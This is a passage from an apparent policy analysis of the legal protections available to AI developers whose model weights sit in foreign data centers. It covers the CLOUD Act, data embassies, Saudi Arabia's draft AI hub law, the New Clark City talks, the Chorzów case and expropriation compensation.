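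Strict rules can also push training abroad. Geopolitechs describes a workaround where Chinese companies send training data abroad, train on foreign computing power, and bring the finished parameters back, though China's rules on exporting data hinder this. So the claim that residency rules attract weights holds best for inference on sensitive data, in countries where the customers are worth the risk.

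A developer that does send its weights to a host state can cut the servers there off from the rest of its network, as Apple did in China. A host that took over the site would get the models stored there but could not use it to reach the developer's other models. Confidential computing with keys held outside the host state would also help, within the limits described earlier.

### The CLOUD Act

The United States claims the opposite, that a company's home state can reach data abroad through the company. In 2013 Microsoft refused to obey a US warrant for a customer's emails because they were on a server in Dublin. An appeals court agreed with Microsoft in 2016. Congress settled the matter with the CLOUD Act of March 2018, a few weeks after Apple's handover in Guizhou. Under the act, a provider of communications or cloud services that is subject to US jurisdiction must produce customer data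 in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is. The act gives the government no new right to search at will, and the government still needs a warrant for the content of messages.

The act also allows agreements that let foreign governments send their own orders directly to US companies. According to Apple's figures, the United Kingdom made 3,296 ordinary account requests in the second half of 2025 and got content in two cases, but it also sent between 2,000 and 2,499 warrants for content under its agreement with Washington. A friendly government can therefore get data from an American company without local servers or a residency law.

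The EU has adopted much the same principle. Since August 2026 its e-evidence regulation has let courts and prosecutors in one member state order a provider in another to produce data, wherever it is stored.

### When two orders conflict

A US court may order a company to produce data from a server abroad when the host state forbids it. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or police force without official approval. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court's order for personal data is not enforceable in itself unless it rests on an international agreement. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to guard against unlawful foreign government access to non-personal data, which would probably include model weights.

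The CLOUD Act has a narrow procedure for such conflicts. The provider can ask the court to cancel the order if the customer is not American and lives abroad, and if compliance could break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States. China has no such agreement. In cases the procedure doesn't cover, the judge weighs the interests of both countries, the importance of the evidence, and the hardship for the company.

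American judges often enforce US orders even when they conflict with foreign law. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records in an investigation of North Korean sanctions evasion. The banks had argued that Chinese law required the United States to request the records through the Chinese government. The case concerned bank subpoenas rather than the CLOUD Act, but a cloud company with a server in China could also have to choose between obeying an American order and obeying Chinese law.

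Apple's arrangement in Guizhou could help either side in such a case. Apple tells customers that it controls the encryption keys, which would help a US prosecutor argue that the data is within Apple's control. But it also treats GCBD as the provider, which supports the opposite view. Whatever the court decided, the staff at the data center would be GCBD's, and they are subject to Chinese law.

The host state can also start the conflict. If the UAE ordered a US cloud company to hand over a developer's weights, the US law that kept Apple from giving iCloud content to Chinese police might forbid it, because the weights would be a customer's stored files. That argument is untested, and it would not apply to a developer that ran its own servers. In practice, the company is likely to obey whichever government can harm it more at the time, which may be the host state because it can arrest the company's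 local manager.

### Could the CLOUD Act recover seized weights?

The act would hardly help an owner whose weights a host state had taken. It works through orders to companies, but the weights would be held by a government, which is not a provider and can claim immunity in US courts. A provider that has lost its servers no longer has possession or control of what is on them. Even a successful order would only give US investigators a copy of the weights without deleting the host's, and the owner already has copies.

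The act could help US investigators gather evidence. If a local operator had secretly let officials copy a model, the operator's emails and access logs might be in an account with a US cloud company, and investigators could use a warrant to obtain them from any country. They could obtain the stolen weights the same way if the host state, or someone who had bought the model from it, stored them with an American provider. They could then compare the file with the original and ask a court to order its removal from that provider's servers.

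## Data embassies and immunity: Luxembourg, Saudi Arabia and New Clark City

A company's data center abroad has no diplomatic protection. It is private property on the host state's territory, and the police can enter it on the same terms as any other business. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, by contrast, the host's officials may not enter an embassy without the consent of the head of mission, and they may not search it or requisition anything inside. The embassy's archives are inviolable, meaning that the host may not open, copy or remove them. This protection continues even if the two states break off relations or go to war.

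These rules cover the premises that a diplomatic mission uses for its work, such as representing its government and negotiating with the host. A data center that serves customers is not used for this work, and a company cannot give its own building diplomatic status. Even a government could not be sure that its own servers would qualify if they were outside its embassy. In Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, the law professor Ian Walden calls the enforceability of the convention's rules for such servers "somewhat doubtful", because much depends on whether the host would treat a rack of servers like a consulate. Estonia did not want to be the first to test the point in court, according to Laura Kask, who worked on the question for the Estonian government. It instead negotiated a separate treaty, and the result became known as a data embassy.

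### A room in Luxembourg

Estonia runs most of its public services online. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Estonian officials wanted a copy of the state's essential data outside the country, in case an attack destroyed the servers at home. Euronews (2019) described the data embassy they planned as "nothing more than a room full of servers". Estonia and Luxembourg signed the data embassy agreement on June 20, 2017.

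*Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (2017), published by Luxembourg's parliament, the Chambre des Députés, includes a government memorandum stating that the data center is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention does not apply to it. The data center's protection comes only from the agreement, although much of the agreement's wording follows the convention.

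Article 3 makes the premises inviolable and exempts them from search, requisition, attachment and execution (the last two are ways for a court to freeze or sell property to satisfy a claim). Luxembourg's administrative, judicial, military and police officials may not enter without the approval of Estonia's representative. Article 5 treats the equipment as Estonian state property and gives it immunity from every form of legal process. Together, the two articles rule out almost every lawful way for Luxembourg to take the servers.

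The one exception is that the agreement presumes Estonia's approval for entry in a fire or another emergency that requires immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. The Vienna Convention has no such exception for embassies. A government could invent a gas leak to enter, but that kind of emergency would not entitle it to remove or copy the drives.

Under Article 4, Luxembourg must also protect the room against intrusion and damage to the same standard as its own premises. The memorandum provides for physical security to NATO standards. These protections are valuable against burglars or Russian agents, but much less so against Luxembourg itself, because Luxembourg is responsible for the room's security.

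Article 6 covers the data. Everything Estonia stores in the room counts as Estonian state archives, which Luxembourg may not search or seize. Estonia may use any encryption, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict the room's communications. This last guarantee also protects remote erasure, which the drafters may not have considered. An owner abroad can order its servers to erase themselves only while they are connected, so a host that cut the connection before a raid would be breaking the agreement.

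Under Article 8, disputes between the two governments go to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. Each side has two months to appoint one, and if any appointment is still missing after three months, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make it. The text has no procedure for an emergency order. Copying a 2-terabyte model takes about half an hour, so the arbitrators would rule months after it had been copied.

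Either government can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Even then, under Article 10, Luxembourg may hand the archives and equipment only to Estonia's authorized representative. If nobody can identify one, Luxembourg must guard them like its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia appears. The clause is evidently meant for a situation in which Estonia is occupied and its government has fled or been replaced.

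The agreement protects a room and its contents, but the memorandum states that it grants no privileges or immunities to individuals. Nothing in the agreement would stop the police from arresting an Estonian technician outside the building and asking for the password.

Monaco reached a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. In both cases the guest chose a host it had little reason to fear. Estonia and Luxembourg are allies in the EU and NATO, and the threat Estonia had in mind was Russia. Years without trouble are therefore weak evidence that such an agreement would hold if the host itself wanted what was on the servers.

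### Saudi Arabia's three kinds of hub

Saudi Arabia has proposed a statute that would offer similar protection to companies as well as governments. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on April 14, 2025. In the draft, a "hub" is a data center, or a clearly separate part of one, that operates in Saudi Arabia under foreign law. The "guest country" is the foreign government that makes an agreement with the kingdom. The table follows the summary in *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), by the international law firm CMS.

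| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it hosts | The guest government's own data and systems | A private operator's data and services | Data belonging to a cloud provider's customers |
| Who runs it | The guest government | The private operator | A provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| Whose law applies | The guest country's | The guest country's | That of the foreign state where the customers are based |
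| Immunity | Similar to an embassy's, with privileges for staff | Unclear | None |

A private hub resembles the room in Luxembourg, except that its staff would have some protection too. The law firm Reed Smith says an extended hub needs two agreements, one between the operator and the Saudi authority and another between that authority and the guest country. In a virtual hub, the foreign state's courts could issue binding orders about the customers' data, and Saudi officials would help enforce them. But CMS warns that the Saudi authorities could still intervene at any time if they thought an activity threatened the national interest.

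The consultation on the draft law closed on May 14, 2025. It is uncertain whether the government has adopted the law since then, and a final version could differ from the draft. The law would take effect sixty days after publication in the official gazette.

### Would a company's weights qualify?

The Luxembourg agreement protects data that the Republic of Estonia stores on equipment it owns, so it would not cover an AI developer's ordinary business. If Estonia licensed a model and ran it in the room for its own ministries, the weights would probably count as part of the protected archives, since the definition does not depend on who wrote the files. But Article 7 forbids uses that do not fit the agreement's purpose, so Estonia could not shelter a company's commercial service there.

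The same would presumably hold for a private hub in Saudi Arabia. If the US government ran a licensed model there for its own use, that copy would have something like embassy protection, but a copy of the same model serving the public from a nearby data hall would have none.

The extended hub is the closest fit for a commercial service because it can host a private operator's applications, including a model's weights. The developer would first need the US government to sign an agreement with Saudi Arabia, and then a clear statement that the immunity covers the operator's premises, which CMS finds the draft only suggests. An agreement between governments would still help, because a raid would then breach a promise to the United States as well as one to the company. But the US government might be held responsible for what the company did inside the hub.

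A developer could use a virtual hub more easily, by renting space from an approved Saudi provider. US law would then formally govern its files, but this only determines which rules a court applies to the data. It would not stop police from entering the building, and the provider, as a Saudi company, would have to keep operating under the Saudi government afterwards.

### A promise the host can withdraw

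A statute is weaker protection than a treaty because the host can change it alone. In Saudi Arabia the king enacts laws by royal decree, and no elected parliament can slow a repeal. A treaty binds the state until it ends under its own terms, and under international law the state cannot justify breaking it by passing a new statute. But only the company's home state can enforce such a treaty, and it may have other priorities. A company can invoke a statute itself in the local courts, and the statute may also strengthen a later claim for compensation.

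Under the Saudi draft, the government could withdraw immunity without repealing any law. The Council of Ministers or its delegate could terminate any of the agreements, including those with foreign governments, to protect the kingdom's "safety, national security, and sovereignty", as Reed Smith quotes the text. CMS adds another ground, the end of diplomatic relations with the guest country. Embassies, by contrast, keep their protection when relations break down. The draft would therefore let the host withdraw immunity when, on the earlier calculation, it is most likely to gain from a seizure.

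After termination, the privileges would last for an agreed period or for up to 120 days, depending on the type of hub. Estonia would have 24 months. The difference hardly matters for the weights, because a developer given any notice can erase them the same day. Hardware takes longer to remove. A site with 35,000 chips in 72-chip racks has about 490 racks, so the owner would have to remove about four a day to empty it in 120 days, and the host state would have to allow the removal.

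### New Clark City

The United States appears to have asked for something much larger in the Philippines. In April 2026, the Philippines joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to build AI supply chains, from minerals to chips, that do not depend on China. As part of the initiative, the two governments announced a 4,000-acre (1,620-hectare) "economic security zone" at New Clark City, about 100 kilometers north of Manila on former US military base land. The State Department's fact sheet left the legal framework to be settled later, according to GMA News' *PH, US plan 4,000-acre industrial hub in Luzon Economic Corridor* (2026).

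The Wall Street Journal then reported that the zone would operate under US common law, with protections like those of an American embassy. It would have been the first arrangement of its kind, according to The Indian Express' *Why the Pax Silica-backed Luzon AI hub sparked a sovereignty debate*. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, visited the site on May 18. When reporters asked about the story, Joshua Bingcang, head of the Philippine agency that manages the land, replied, "That's their request, but we did not agree to that." Helberg would not say whether Washington would keep asking, according to The Straits Times' *Philippines rejects special US status for planned Luzon industrial hub*.

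Munoz mentions in passing, in *Operationalizing Pax Silica as the economic anchor of the US-Philippine alliance*, that Helberg later disputed the reports as taken out of context. Bingcang's account is the stronger evidence that the request was real, since his agency was negotiating with the Americans and he confirmed the request on the record while Helberg was in the country. The scope of the request is less clear. Daily Tribune's *US proposes legal protections, diplomatic immunity for AI hub investors* (2026) reports that the negotiators discussed designating the whole hub as diplomatic property, but in the remarks it quotes, Helberg mentions only "durability and certainty" for investors.

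#### What Manila offered instead

The Philippine government offered land on commercial terms, under Philippine law. Bingcang named the act that created his agency as one legal basis. Reports differ on whether the other is the Special Economic Zone Act, which governs foreign firms in the country's industrial zones, or the Investors' Lease Act. The United States would pay no rent for the first two years, and the two sides agreed to settle the remaining terms in that time. In September a trade official, Ceferino Rodolfo, repeated that foreign staff would have no diplomatic immunity, according to the Daily Tribune's *Government defends Philippines' role in Pax Silica* (2026).

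Washington may still get a long lease. In June an official said the two sides were considering 99 years, according to *US-Philippines AI hub could draw $10bn, with a 99-year lease* (Constantin, 2026). Philippine law has allowed foreign investors to lease land for that long since 2025. Such a lease is compatible with the refusal of immunity, because a tenant can still be required to admit police who have a warrant.

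None of this is final. In early November the Philippines was waiting for a US reply to its draft, and the governance of the hub was still under negotiation (Daily Tribune, *Philippines awaits US response on Pax Silica deal, Palace says*, 2026). President Trump visited Manila later that month, but the two governments signed no framework (Docot, *Marcos*, 2026). Officials were still aiming to sign by the end of the year. Munoz lists the US as having agreed to forgo immunity and its own jurisdiction, but that is a negotiating position until a text is signed.

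On November 20 President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said that the site would have no data centers, according to SunStar's *Marcos* (2026). Earlier descriptions of the hub had included AI computing. If Marcos's statement holds, New Clark City will have no AI cluster to seize. The case is still the best available evidence of how a friendly host reacts when the United States asks for immunity for a commercial site.

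#### The argument over jurisdiction

Filipino objections begin with the history of the land. American forces once used Clark as a base, and in 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a treaty that would have let the United States keep bases in the country (Smith, 2026, *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal*). Exempting the same land from Philippine courts 35 years later would look to many voters like a reversal of that decision. The Center for Environmental Concerns, a Philippine campaign group, argues in *Pax Silica and the Cost of "Progress"* (2026) that the project would keep the country in a "subordinate role" as a supplier of resources and sites even if Philippine law applied there.

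The size of the New Clark City hub also raises a practical objection. Estonia's immunity covers a room where nobody lives and few people work. The Philippine government expects the hub to employ at least 130,000 people, and an estimated 200 members of the indigenous Aeta community live in one part of the site. If the whole zone had the status of an embassy, it would be unclear which police would investigate a fatal factory accident, or which court would hear a family that refused to move.

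Investors have a reasonable case too, because Philippine presidents serve a single six-year term and a successor may drop what the last one promised. Helberg said that costly investments need to "outlive administrations in both of our countries", according to The Next Web's *The US is building a 4,000-acre AI hub in the Philippines*. Alvin Camba, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, called the Philippines "one of the hardest places to invest in". He thought US jurisdiction would have made the project more viable and protected its technology from changes of leadership, but he expected strong opposition. His remarks appear in the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy's *Trump's attempt to recolonize a piece of the Philippines*, which summarizes other reporting. The article also quotes Jeffrey Bean of the Observer Research Foundation America, who considered such terms a "near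 no-go" for almost any sovereign state.

Rodolfo does not dispute that investors need stable rules. According to SunStar's *Pax Silica simply a manufacturing investment*, he said that both governments had reached this view and that it was not an American demand. The disagreement is over how to provide that stability. For a chip-packaging plant, a long lease and a contract with an arbitration clause deal with most of the risk, because money can replace the machines. Munoz adds that the Philippine agency could build US-vetted security into the site under its existing powers. Immunity would have removed a whole 1,620-hectare district from local jurisdiction, even though ordinary contracts mostly solve the problem.

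Model weights are the exception, because compensation cannot recover a copy once it has been taken. A company that wanted to protect them would need protection only for the server rooms. A host could much more easily grant a request on the scale of the Luxembourg agreement, covering one sealed building and a short list of staff. This would probably still need a treaty, which in the Philippines requires the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. According to Munoz, Bingcang kept the project within existing law partly to avoid going to Congress.

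### When the host enters anyway

Without immunity, a host state that raids a data center can usually find some law that permits it, and the owner has to argue that the law did not apply or that officials misused it. A treaty like Estonia's makes entry without consent a breach even if the officers have a warrant, and the owner's government becomes the injured party. Other governments also have a reason to object, since they have their own embassies to protect.

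Some states have violated embassies despite the consequences. In April 2024, Ecuadorian police broke into Mexico's embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice president who had taken refuge there. Mexico cut diplomatic relations and sued at the International Court of Justice, but Ecuador kept him in custody. Militants occupied the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979 with the approval of Iran's new leaders. In 1980 the court ordered Iran to release the hostages and return the building and its archives. Iran held the hostages until January 1981, and the embassy is now a museum. The occupiers also pieced together shredded documents and published them in dozens of volumes. The archives were inviolable under the Vienna Convention, but a court order could not restore their secrecy after they had been copied.

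In the earlier calculation, immunity would mainly raise C, the loss that the home state and its allies could impose on the host. It would do little to deter a host that already expected a complete break, as Iran's leaders did in 1979, or to address secret copying unless somebody discovered it.

Immunity is more useful against governments that generally obey the law. A regulator in such a country could not order the operator to decrypt the weights, and a judge could not let a creditor's bailiffs remove the racks. The owner could also refuse entry to the landlord's technicians and use its own staff for every repair, which would make it harder for a host to have someone install the devices used in the 2025 attacks. Estonia's agreement explicitly bars only officials, so a company negotiating a similar one would benefit from having it bar contractors too.

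## The Chorzów factory and the law of expropriation

An owner whose data center has no immunity can still claim compensation if the host state takes it. The leading case on how much a state must pay concerns a nitrate factory at Chorzów, in Upper Silesia, which Poland took over in 1922. Poland gained the plant from one company and the technical knowledge used to run it from another, much as one company may own AI servers and another the model on them.

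In 1915 the German government hired a Bavarian company, Bayerische Stickstoffwerke, to build the Chorzów factory and run it until 1941 using the company's own patents, licenses and experience. In December 1919 the government sold the factory to a new German company, Oberschlesische Stickstoffwerke, and the Bavarian company stayed on as manager. Chorzów was in the part of Upper Silesia that Germany ceded to Poland in 1922. A convention that the two countries signed in Geneva that May protected German businesses in the ceded territory. For fifteen years, Poland could expropriate a large factory there only if an international commission found that expropriation was indispensable to keeping the factory running.

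On July 1, 1922, a Polish court replaced the owner with the Polish Treasury in the land register. Two days later the government's delegate, the chemist Ignacy Mościcki, took charge of the factory and its movable property, patents and licenses. Poland argued that this was not an expropriation because the 1919 sale was a sham, so the factory had remained the property of the German state and then passed to Poland under the Treaty of Versailles.

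### Full reparation

Germany sued in the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. In May 1926 the Court found that the sale was genuine and that the takeover violated the Geneva convention. The Permanent Court of International Justice (1927) then ruled that it could also decide what Poland owed. A state that breaks a treaty must repair the harm, even if the treaty doesn't mention reparation.

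Poland meanwhile sued in its own courts, and in November 1927 a court in Katowice ruled that the German company had never validly owned the land. The international court gave that ruling no effect, because a national court cannot undo an international judgment. If a host state seized servers and then had its own courts approve the seizure, an international court would probably disregard that approval too.

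In the Permanent Court of International Justice's *The Factory At Chorzow (Claim for Indemnity) (The Merits)* (1928), the judges distinguished a lawful expropriation from an unlawful seizure. If a state has the right to expropriate and merely fails to pay, it owes

V₀ + interest

where V₀ is the value of the business on the day of the taking. If it had no right to take the business at all, it must as far as possible "wipe-out all the consequences of the illegal act". It must return the business or, if that is impossible, pay

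V₁ + L

where V₁ is the value on the day of compensation and L is any loss that returning the business would not have covered. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a state would pay the same whether or not it had obeyed the law. Germany had already given up on getting the factory back, because after almost five years of Polish operation it was no longer the same plant.

### The plant and the know-how

Germany claimed about 60 million Reichsmarks for the owner and 20 million for the Bavarian company. The Court refused to add the two together because the Bavarian company's earnings from Chorzów would have come out of the owner's, so Poland would have paid for some of the same loss twice. Instead, it chose a lump sum for the whole business, including its land, equipment, contracts, processes and future prospects. The Court therefore treated the know-how as part of the factory's value and did not price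 it separately.

Germany also argued that the Bavarian company's other factories could suffer if a competitor had unlawfully learned the company's methods and used them against it. This claim is the part of the case closest to stolen model weights. The Court rejected it for lack of evidence, because it could not tell whether Chorzów still used the Bavarian methods or whether its products reached the same markets as the company's. It added that such damage was too uncertain to take into account.

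Similarly, an AI developer would have to prove that the host was running the developer's model and not one like it, and that the developer had lost business as a result. A watermark in the weights could help prove the first point, but only if somebody could test the host's model, which a defense ministry would be unlikely to allow.

Germany also asked the Court to stop Poland from exporting nitrated lime and ammonium nitrate to Germany, the United States, France and Italy until June 30, 1931. Failing that, it wanted Poland to stop making ammonium nitrate at Chorzów. The Court refused both requests. Germany had not explained its choice of countries or date, and gave no details of any patents that a ban might protect. A ban would also have compensated Germany twice, because the lump sum already covered the factory's future profits, including those from exports. Once Poland had paid, it would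 have the right to keep running the factory.

If a developer is awarded the full value of its model, the host state could use this reasoning to argue that paying the award bought it the right to use the weights. The developer might therefore do better to claim only the business it lost and to state that it is not granting a license.

The Court never set the amount of compensation. It ordered an expert valuation in September 1928, but the Polish Treasury and the two companies settled that November. The Permanent Court of International Justice (1929) recorded the settlement the following May and closed the case. Poland kept the factory. The dispute had lasted more than six years. The two governments had roughly agreed on the amounts by early 1927, but their talks failed, mainly because Poland wanted to deduct money that it said Germany owed for social insurance.

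### When a state may take foreign property

International law today allows a state to expropriate foreign property under certain conditions. *Expropriation*, a study by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, lists four: the taking must serve a public purpose, must not discriminate, must follow due process and must come with compensation. The OECD has a similar list for customary law, which applies even without a treaty. Many treaties are more specific about compensation. Reinisch and Schreuer's *International Protection of Investments* gives a model clause that requires it to be "prompt, adequate and effective".

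Servers are the easy case, because a government that shuts the owner out of the data centre has plainly expropriated property, though wartime requisition has its own rules. Keeping hospitals or the army running would usually count as a public purpose. The host would have more trouble showing that it had not discriminated if it took an American company's servers and left identical, locally owned ones alone.

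Due process normally requires the host state to give the owner notice and a chance to be heard before expropriation, which would let the owner erase the model weights first. A host that wants the weights would therefore have to either risk losing them or seize them unlawfully without notice.

### Control without title

A government can also expropriate property indirectly, by leaving the owner's title intact but taking everything that makes the title useful. Open takings have become rare because they damage a state's reputation with investors, according to *Expropriation* (Dolzer, 2022). In an indirect expropriation, the state typically denies that it has expropriated anything and offers no compensation.

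Under the US model investment treaty, tribunals must consider the economic impact of the government's action, its interference with the investor's reasonable expectations, and its character. Non-discriminatory regulation to protect public welfare is not expropriation except in rare circumstances. UNCTAD says the economic loss must be total or nearly total. An order reserving a tenth of a cluster for hospitals would fall well short of that, but one that replaced the managers and chose every customer would probably qualify as expropriation if it lasted long enough.

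In *Wena Hotels v. Egypt* (2000), a tribunal found that Egypt had expropriated two hotels by letting a state company hold them for about a year, even though the investor got them back. A hotel can reopen after a year with most of its value intact, but an AI chip held that long would lose a fifth of its working life.

Dolzer explains that a government must also use its public authority to expropriate something, and that merely breaking a contract, as any company might, is not enough. If G42 locked OpenAI out of a hall at Stargate UAE over an alleged breach of their contract, the Emirati government could call it a commercial dispute. OpenAI would need evidence that the alleged breach was a pretext and that the state had ordered the lockout.

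Most investment treaties also promise "full protection and security", which obliges the host to take reasonable care to protect the investment from violence by anyone. In 1990 a tribunal ordered Sri Lanka to pay $460,000 over a shrimp farm destroyed during an operation against rebels. The tribunal could not establish who had destroyed the farm, but it found that the government had failed to take sensible precautions. The same duty would cover an attack on a data center by a mob or by soldiers acting without orders. Tribunals disagree about whether the duty extends beyond physical harm, so a host that ignored a spy copying weights might not be in breach.

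### Security exceptions

Many treaties exempt measures that a state needs to protect its essential security, and a host that seized a frontier model would almost certainly invoke such a clause. In 2011 India canceled a contract that gave Devas, a company with foreign investors, the use of satellite capacity and radio spectrum. The Indian government said the armed forces and other public services needed the spectrum. The foreign investors brought claims under two treaties. One tribunal accepted the security argument for 60% of the spectrum and found that India had expropriated the rest. The other rejected the security argument entirely and found that India had treated the investor in that case unfairly.

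A security defense is likely to be stronger for weights than for spectrum, especially if the host's power grid or air defenses depend on the AI model. The US model treaty exempts whatever a state itself "considers necessary" for its security. Under that wording, a tribunal may have little to check beyond whether the government acted in good faith.

### Are copied weights an investment?

Investment treaties protect investments in the host's territory, and Dolzer notes that they usually define "investment" broadly enough to cover intellectual property and contracts. A developer would argue that its copy of the weights in Abu Dhabi is an asset there, since it runs on local machines and earns money from local customers. The host would reply that the research, the spending and the original file are all in California, and that a copy sent over a cable is an export rather than an investment.

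No tribunal appears to have ruled on model weights, but the host's argument has some support. In 2013 a tribunal rejected claims against the United States by Apotex, a Canadian drug company. Apotex had developed and made its drugs in Canada and applied for US approval to sell them. The tribunal found that Apotex had no investment in the United States.

A developer would be in a stronger position if it had a subsidiary in the host country with a license to run the model, because the license would be a contractual right in that country. Its position would be weakest if it had no local presence and only let a cloud company host the model. UNCTAD adds that the host state's law determines whether the right exists. In many countries, it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights, which are numbers produced by training.

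The owner also keeps its own copy of the weights, and its service may never stop, so tribunals would disagree about whether the host had taken anything. In *Electrabel v. Hungary*, the tribunal looked at the investor's business as a whole. On that approach, a company that still runs a profitable data center has lost too little for an expropriation. In *Middle East Cement v. Egypt*, the tribunal examined an import license and a ship separately and found that Egypt had expropriated both. A tribunal could also consider weights separately, because a developer can license a model without selling anything else.

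The developer would still have to show that it had lost nearly all the value of the weights. Its best argument is that they were valuable because nobody else had them. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about secret data that a pesticide company had submitted to regulators. The Court treated the right to exclude others as central to a trade secret, so a government could destroy the company's property by disclosing the data, even though the company still had a copy. The decision concerned the US Constitution and does not bind investment tribunals.

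This argument is much stronger if the host publishes the weights than if it keeps them in a ministry, where commercial rivals still cannot get them. If the ministry keeps them, the developer would probably have a better chance with a claim for unfair treatment, which does not require a total loss.

### Trade secrets

The UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and Malaysia belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and are bound by TRIPS, its agreement on intellectual property. Article 39 requires members to let companies prevent others from acquiring, disclosing or using secret information without consent "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". The information must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and be subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. Closed weights should meet the first two conditions. Confidential computing could help owners meet the third, which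 gives them a legal as well as a technical reason to use it.

Article 39 is a poor fit for government seizures because it covers commercial practices, and a ministry with a court order can argue that it is not a competitor. The company cannot bring a WTO case itself and must persuade its home state to do so. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a state that loses can block the ruling by appealing.

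TRIPS also has a security exception, which Saudi Arabia has used. A pirate broadcaster called beoutQ had copied the sports channels of Qatar's beIN while Saudi Arabia and Qatar had broken off relations. In 2020 a WTO panel accepted that security concerns could justify measures that kept beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, but not the failure to prosecute the pirates. Saudi Arabia appealed, and the two countries later ended the case.

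Trade-secret law is more useful against whoever gets the model next. Article 39 extends to third parties who knew the information was stolen or were grossly negligent in not knowing. US and EU law also let owners sue companies that use stolen secrets. An owner might use such lawsuits to keep a stolen model out of large markets, which is roughly what Germany wanted for Chorzów's ammonium nitrate. Border controls would help little. The US International Trade Commission can block goods made with stolen secrets, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that this power does not cover digital data sent over the internet.

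### What the loss is worth

Suppose a host seizes the servers at the 100 MW site described earlier after they have run for two years, and gets a readable copy of a model. The hardware cost $2.5 billion and has three years left of its five-year life, so it is worth about $1.5 billion to its owner. The earlier estimate of $1.1 billion was its value to the host, but compensation depends on the owner's loss.

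For the weights, the value of lost exclusivity is

E = s × [P₁ / (1 + r) + P₂ / (1 + r)²]

where P₁ and P₂ are the profits the developer expected from the model over the next two years, r is the discount rate, and s is the share of those profits it loses because somebody else has the weights. Assume that the model would have earned $3 billion and then $1 billion before newer models replaced it. At a discount rate of 10%, those profits are worth about $3.6 billion on the day of the seizure.

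| What the tribunal measures | Assumption | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Three-fifths of the purchase price | $1.5 billion |
| Replacing the file | New drives and staff time | A few thousand dollars |
| Development cost | One model | $500 million |
| Lost exclusivity, if only ministries use the model | s = 1% | $36 million |
| Lost exclusivity, if the host sells access | s = 10% | $360 million |
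| Lost exclusivity, if the host publishes the weights | s = 60% | $2.1 billion |

The assumptions about the model are illustrative, but a tribunal could value the same file at a few thousand dollars or at more than the servers are worth, depending on the method it uses.

Development cost is a flawed compromise because the developer still has the model, so it has not lost what it spent. In the Chorzów case, the judges warned that construction cost may differ from value, especially for a factory that a government built urgently in wartime. They also distrusted the market evidence. Weeks before the takeover, the owner's parent company had offered a Swiss firm half the shares for 5 million francs, but the Court thought fear of a Polish seizure probably explained the offer.

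The Chorzów standard values property on the day of compensation, which helps the owner of a growing business. But if an award came four years after the seizure, the servers would be six years old and nearly worthless. One of the judges, Ernst Rabel, wrote separately that breaking the law should never leave the taker better off, and that the owner should get at least the value on the day of the taking, with interest. With simple interest at 6%, the rate Germany had asked for, that would be about $1.9 billion for the hardware.

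No such minimum solves the problem for model weights, because the owner's loss depends on what the host state does later. The host could keep the model within its ministries until the tribunal awards $36 million, and then publish it. A tribunal that followed the Chorzów judges would refuse to count possible publication when setting the award, because it would still be uncertain.

Compensation also cannot make the weights secret again. Germany could have asked for its factory back, but the developer already has the file and instead needs the host to delete every copy. A tribunal could order the deletion and the host could agree to it, but nobody could prove that no copy remained.

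### Four hosts without a US treaty

The United States does not appear to have an investment treaty in force with the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India or Malaysia. A US company could still be covered if it invested through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the host state. The table gives examples of such routes and shows whether each host state belongs to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank body that administers many investment treaty cases.

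| Host | Possible route for a US company | ICSID member? |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | A subsidiary in the United Kingdom or Germany | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | A subsidiary in Japan, Germany or Singapore | Yes |
| India | Few routes, such as a subsidiary in the UAE | No |
| Malaysia | A subsidiary in Singapore or Japan, under the trans-Pacific trade agreement (CPTPP) | Yes |

India has ended most of its older investment treaties. Its 2024 treaty with the UAE generally requires an investor to spend three years in the Indian courts before going to arbitration.

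Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* advises investors to arrange their treaty coverage before a dispute is foreseeable. The law firm brings such claims and labels the memo "Attorney Advertising", so it has an interest in presenting treaties as useful, which makes its warnings about their limits more persuasive. Some treaties deny protection to companies without substantial business in the country they claim as home. A tribunal may also reject an investor that restructured after the dispute became foreseeable, which is why the tobacco company Philip Morris lost its case against Australia in 2015. A US cloud company with hundreds of staff in Singapore would have a reasonable chance of suing Malaysia, but one that opened a Singapore office after the first threat would not.

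A treaty claim also has to come from a foreign investor. If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, it would generally have no treaty claim against its own government. OpenAI could claim only for its own rights, such as a contract to use the computing power. If US investors bought most of G42, as Emirati officials have reportedly promised, they might gain a claim by holding their shares through a country that has an investment treaty with the UAE.

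A company can also negotiate protection by contract. In *Tips For US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (2025), Hajjaji, a lawyer at Covington & Burling, notes that investors in the Gulf often choose arbitration in Abu Dhabi's or Dubai's financial free zone, each of which has its own common-law courts, and recommends waivers of state immunity where they apply. But a contract with a landlord normally binds only the landlord, so the developer would want the government to sign as well.

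Failing that, the United States could take up the claim itself, as Germany did. Germany was able to sue because the Geneva convention gave the Court jurisdiction over disputes about German property in Polish Upper Silesia. The United States would need the UAE's consent to go to court, and would more likely negotiate or impose sanctions.

### Collecting from a state

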